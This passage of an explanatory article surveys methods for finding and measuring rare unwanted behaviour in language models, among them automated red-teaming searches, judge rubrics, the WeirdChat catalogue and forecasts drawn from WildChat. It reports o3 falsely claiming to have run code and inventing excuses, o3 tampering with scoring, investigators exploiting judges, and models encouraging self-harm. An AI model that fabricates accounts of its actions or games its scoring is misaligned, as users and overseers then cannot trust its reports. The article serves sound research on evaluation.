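where *S* is the judge's score and λ is a positive number that sets its weight. The term λ*S* replaces log *s*. This avoids a practical problem, since the log of zero is minus infinity and a single response without the behaviour would ruin the whole average. With λ*S*, that response only lowers the average by a finite amount, and a response that partly shows the behaviour gets partial credit.

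The same derivation shows that the average of this quantity is a lower bound on log E_p[exp(λ*S*)], which is not quite the log of the rate. When *S* can only be 0 or 1, one can convert between them. If *r* is the rate and *B* the bound, then

*r* ≥ (exp(*B*) − 1) / (exp(λ) − 1).

In the invented example, with λ = 10 and a proposal that always gives the first response, this comes to 0.00995, almost the same as the 0.010 from the simpler formula. With λ = 2, the right-hand side is negative and therefore useless, so λ has to be fairly large when the behaviour is rare.

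Used as a reward, the bound can distinguish between the two prompts that both seem to fail, because the subject model doesn't have to produce the behaviour during training. It only assigns probabilities to responses already sampled from the proposal, and a prompt that makes those responses more probable gets a higher reward.

The bound can show that a behaviour is at least as common as some figure, but a low value doesn't show that the behaviour is rare, because the proposal may be poor. The bound also holds only on average, so an estimate from a few responses can exceed the true rate. In the even split above, a tester who drew one response would get 0.02 or 0.002, and 0.02 is well above the true rate.

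### When the judge is wrong

The bound applies to what the judge detects, which may not be the behaviour itself. Suppose a behaviour occurs once in a million responses and the judge wrongly reports it once in a thousand. In a million responses, the judge will report about 1,000 false cases along with the real one. An investigator trained on those reports may learn to find the judge's mistakes.

Li and colleagues saw some of this in their experiments, where investigators earned high scores by exploiting weaknesses in the judge. They suggested giving judges tools or external databases for checking claims. A more precise rubric, such as one that excludes fiction, would help in cases like the vampire story. But training pushes the investigator towards whatever the rubric doesn't exclude, so someone still has to read a sample of the successful transcripts.

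Comparing a judge's scores with human labels gives some idea of how far to trust the judge. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) generates scenarios for a behaviour and measures how often and how severely it occurs. Its scores correlated strongly with labels the researchers had assigned by hand. But a judge that does well on such scenarios may do worse on an investigator's output, because the investigator has had thousands of attempts to learn which outputs the judge scores wrongly.

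### How often would users see it?

Even with a perfect judge, finding a prompt that elicits the behaviour doesn't show how often users would send that prompt. The propensity bound doesn't either, because it takes the prompt as given.

Murray and colleagues tested whether the behaviour depends on a prompt's exact wording, modelling their test on one by Chowdhury and his colleagues. They took the 45 best prompts from each of nine searches, wrote 20 variations of each that kept its substance, and sampled 100 responses to every variation. The unwanted behaviour typically appeared in tens of per cent of responses, and rewording lowered the rate only slightly. This makes it more likely that users will run into the behaviour, since they don't have to use the exact words, but the test doesn't show how many of them will raise the subject.

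In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) look for categories of queries rather than individual prompts. They argue that prompt optimisation tends to find text that real users are unlikely to write, while a category can be broad enough to occur in real use and still narrow enough to cause the behaviour reliably. A company could also estimate what share of its traffic falls into a category, which is hardly possible for a single prompt.

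In July 2026, Transluce published *Toward a public science of model behavior*, which calls existing studies of model behaviour fairly ad hoc. It proposes test environments that resemble real use, reliable automated judges and sound ways of comparing systems.

Comparisons between models are particularly sensitive to the strength of the search. *BLOOM-WILT* adds a stronger search to Bloom by having the model that writes the prompts revise its strategy after seeing earlier scores. It found more of the unwanted behaviour than Bloom did in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour. For encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, the average rose from 51% to 100%. The stronger search also changed the models' safety ranking, so a model that looks safer than others may only be harder for one particular method to search.

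### Access to the model

Murray and colleagues criticise the June 2025 method for needing access to the model's inner workings (white-box access) and for having to train agents by reinforcement learning, which they say limits how flexibly it can explore.

The first criticism is that the method requires access to the subject model that outsiders may not have. To calculate log *p*, a tester needs the probability that the subject model assigns to a response it didn't generate. Anyone can get this from an open-weight model, but a company that offers only a chat service need not reveal it. Making a proposal by modifying the subject model requires even more access. This is a serious limitation for a lab that wants outsiders to be able to check commercial models, though a company can still use the method on its own models or give an outside evaluator the necessary access.

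Murray and colleagues' own method, SURF, needs only the tested model's responses. It describes prompts by attributes such as topic, language or format. In each round, a model typically writes 360 prompts from combinations of up to five attributes, and a judge scores the responses from 0 to 100. Attributes that appeared in high-scoring cases are then more likely to be used in the next round. Because SURF doesn't train a model, a tester can switch to a new behaviour by writing a new rubric.

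The method worked on closed models from several companies. When Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. In a search for unjustified refusals, all 75 final prompts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, compared with 1% against Claude Opus 4.5. These prompts had survived many rounds of selection, so the figures, like Transluce's, don't measure how often users meet the behaviour.

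SURF offers wider access but no propensity bound. It learns only from responses that the subject model gives, so it has little to build on when a behaviour never appears in the early rounds, which is the case the bound was designed for. The second criticism, about flexibility, applies less to the 2025 ICML work, where one investigator handled thousands of rubrics after being trained once. But access still determines which models outsiders can study most closely, and Transluce's *WeirdChat* (2026), a later catalogue of unexpected behaviour, also draws on open-weight models.

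## Records of how particular models behave

OpenAI did not publish the parameters of o3, the reasoning model it released on 16 April 2025, so outside researchers could study it only through conversation. Transluce had early access, and on release day it published *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*, by Chowdhury, Daniel Johnson, Vincent Huang, Steinhardt and Schwettmann. The version they tested had no tool for running code, but it often told users that it had run some, and it made up further details when they questioned it.

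### Code that never ran

Human testers noticed these claims first. To study them more widely, the team built an investigator agent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and had it converse with o3. The agent followed written instructions and needed access only to o3's replies. The testers and the agent produced more than a thousand conversations. Automated classifiers picked out the false claims, and the team used Docent, Transluce's tool for analysing transcripts, to look for recurring types.

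In one conversation, a tester asked for a random prime number. o3 supplied a number and said it had tested it. When the tester asked how, o3 described running a standard primality test in Python, though there had never been a Python session. When the tester pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 replied that its program had found a real prime and that the mistake came from copying the number into the chat. The tester then asked for the real prime, and o3 said it was lost because the Python session had closed. In another conversation, o3 claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT.

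The tester could show that the first claim was false because anyone can check whether a number is prime, but a user who asks for a statistical analysis or a simulation may have no similar way to check the result.

The team also tested other OpenAI models. The earlier reasoning models o1 and o3-mini made the same kind of claim, and the reasoning models as a group did so more often than the GPT models. The comparison is imperfect because the investigator's follow-up questions depended on each model's answers, so the conversations differed.

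### Possible causes

Chowdhury and his colleagues offered several possible explanations. Some apply to any chat model: models state falsehoods as fact, and they learn to please their users and to exploit flaws in how their training is scored. These don't explain why the reasoning models did worse, so the team also looked at how OpenAI trains them.

One possible cause is reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. A model trained this way gets no reward for admitting that it can't do a task, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a positive expected reward. Pretending to run code might also help a model work through some problems in training, and the habit could then persist in situations where it misleads people. Chowdhury told TechCrunch that this kind of reinforcement learning may amplify problems that the usual later stages of training reduce but don't remove.

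OpenAI's own results fit the guessing hypothesis. Its system card for o3, the safety report it publishes with a model, gives scores on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. o3 answered 59% correctly and 33% wrongly, compared with 47% and 16% for the earlier o1. OpenAI wrote that o3 makes more claims overall and that it needed more research to understand why. These errors were about people, though, and a model might guess freely about people while describing its own actions accurately.

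METR tested earlier versions of o3 and found direct evidence that the model exploited scoring in roughly 1% of all attempts. In one task, where o3 had to make a program run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs.

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested the link with reasoning more directly in *The Reasoning Trap*, which cites the o3 study as one of its starting points. They wrote requests that require a particular tool, such as one that looks up the current time in a named place, and then withheld the tool. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, invented a tool or its output in 34.8% of cases. The researchers trained two versions of it by reinforcement learning on the same tasks with the same rewards. The rate rose to 41.4% in the version that called tools directly and to 90.2% in the version that had to reason first. Training on mathematics problems without tools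 also raised the rate.

This is the best support for the idea that training models to reason makes them invent tool use. But the version that reasoned first also learned the training task much better, with a reward of 0.45 compared with 0.28, so some of the gap may come from more effective training. The effect was also much smaller in a larger model, Qwen3-32B, where the rate rose only from 5.1% to 8.8% when Yin and colleagues switched reasoning on.

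The last hypothesis is that o3 made up plausible stories about how it had reached its answers because OpenAI's reasoning models did not see their reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. This could explain why o3 added to its stories when questioned, but not why it made a false claim in a first reply, when the reasoning is still available. A direct test would ask a model the same follow-up questions with and without its earlier reasoning in view.

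### OpenAI's response

In its system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI cited the Transluce study when it stated that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5's reasoning version to behave differently by giving it tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for admitting so. Some coding tasks needed network access that the model lacked, some web tools returned only errors, and some questions referred to an image that wasn't there.

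OpenAI then measured how often each model's responses were deceptive in similar situations:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

These tests closely resemble the training, so they probably overstate how far the improvement extends. The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer. GPT-5 recognised 53% of them and o3 recognised 44%.

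OpenAI also ran an automated monitor over the models' reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of real use. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final GPT-5. On an internal test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. False alarms could make up a larger share of the flags in ordinary traffic, where deception is rarer. Even so, the figures suggest that deception also occurs outside adversarial testing. They cover many kinds of deception, some minor, so they are not rates of invented code runs.

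### WeirdChat

With *WeirdChat*, released on 21 July 2026, Chowdhury and five co-authors tried to catalogue many kinds of behaviour, whereas the o3 study had followed one kind in one family of models. The public dataset groups over 175,000 annotated transcripts into more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour. The transcripts come from six open-weight models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions of Qwen3.6. The team searched for harm to users, inappropriate or illicit behaviour, bad advice, misinformation, and models misrepresenting their own actions, as o3 had.

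Some of the results are merely odd. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked in English whether to throw someone off an overcrowded lifeboat. Other models made up a name for the user. In the most serious cases, models encouraged users to injure or kill themselves, though the prompts did not ask for this.

Every case starts from a single user prompt. To find the prompts, the team used a white-box method, which gradually changes prompts to bring them closer to producing a chosen behaviour. They also used a black-box method, which generates many prompts, tests them all, and needs only the model's responses.

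A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, then scored the responses using rubrics, each a sequence of yes-or-no questions that led to a verdict. The search revealed gaps in early versions of the rubrics. For instance, the first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as a harmful recommendation.

The team revised each rubric over several rounds. In each round, a person read transcripts that the search had found using the draft rubric and labelled whether each showed the behaviour. Where the judge disagreed, another language model rewrote the rubric to match the person's labels. This continued until the judge and the person agreed consistently. Searching against each draft exposes loopholes well but is less good at revealing what the judge misses, since a person who reads mainly what the search has found will see few cases that the judge wrongly passed over.

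Responses that mix safe advice with dangerous content are also hard to judge. One dangerous response urged the user to call a crisis line, so a rubric that only checked for safe advice would have passed it. Gemma judged its own responses as well as those of the other five models, which makes the human labels more important, because a model may miss faults in its own responses.

The team clustered similar prompts from the successful transcripts into 1,300 patterns, with an average of about 135 transcripts each. The number of patterns depends on how fine the clusters are, so it is not a count of separate faults.

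The next step was to estimate how often each behaviour occurs by drawing many new responses from the model. This corrects for luck in the search. If the search tries 1,000 prompts that each produce a behaviour 1% of the time, about ten will produce it on the first attempt and, judged by that attempt alone, would seem to work every time. New responses to those ten prompts bring the estimate back towards 1%. Some of WeirdChat's behaviours appear in about 1% of responses, while others appear consistently. Low rates are hard to estimate precisely, since one case in 100 responses is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%.

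Finally, a language model ranked the entries by how surprising or potentially dangerous they were, and the team converted the rankings into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The scores help readers find the most striking of the 1,300 entries, but they measure danger poorly because a harmless surprise, such as a switch to Russian, can also score high.

WeirdChat is strong evidence that these behaviours exist and recur, and because the models are open-weight, anyone can rerun the prompts. It doesn't explain the behaviours. Transluce acknowledges that it has no good explanation for why DeepSeek-V4-Flash replies in Russian, and suggests testing which parts of a prompt matter, tracing behaviours to training data, and examining the models' internals. The rates also don't measure how often users encounter a behaviour.

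### Rates in real use

OpenAI researchers instead approached that last problem by starting with real conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators had offered free access to older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024 to people who agreed to share their chats.

Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five newer OpenAI models each write a new final reply. A judge model checked the replies for 19 kinds of unwanted behaviour. The researchers compared how often each kind appeared with OpenAI's private estimates for the same models in real use, which drew on roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

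The public data gave a rough but useful forecast. Predictions for GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 were off by a factor of about three on average. Across all five models, 95% of predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, so the method could still distinguish common failures from rare ones.

WildChat did much worse on six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, where errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. These categories include lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, so the kind of false claim that Transluce found in o3 is among those that old public chats predict least well. One exception was GPT-5.1's habit of superficially calling a search tool as if it were a calculator, which occurred with WildChat at a rate similar to the real one.

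WeirdChat and the WildChat method complement each other. Suppose a behaviour appears in 40% of responses to a kind of prompt that accounts for one in ten million prompts. Users would see it about four times in every 100 million responses, and a sample of 100,000 conversations would almost certainly contain no examples. A targeted search could find the behaviour, and data on real use, most of which companies hold, would show how rare the prompt was.

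### Longer conversations and closer access

WeirdChat uses single prompts, so it leaves out behaviour that develops over a conversation, such as o3's story about the lost prime, which took several questions to emerge. On 31 August 2026, Transluce announced a multi-turn evaluation of how models handle mental health. Chowdhury praised it that month and said he would like to see the approach applied to other alignment questions. He has published little about measurement in general beyond the studies, but the comment fits his research, which now centres on automated ways of finding and documenting what models tend to do.

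Other work at Transluce records how AI systems behave in real use. In September 2026, the lab reported that AI agents appeared to have used aggressive techniques to get public data from American and Canadian government websites. It may be impossible to tell which model was responsible for such incidents. Volunteers writing for Transluce in October could not identify the model or operator behind some of the activity they found.

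Transluce should get a closer look at models in its planned assessment inside OpenAI than it had at o3. Transluce says its staff will be able to read the full reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. The full reasoning could help show whether a model that made a false claim had planned to deceive the user or had no record of what it did.

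Transluce will still have much less access than an OpenAI employee. Its staff can request more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.
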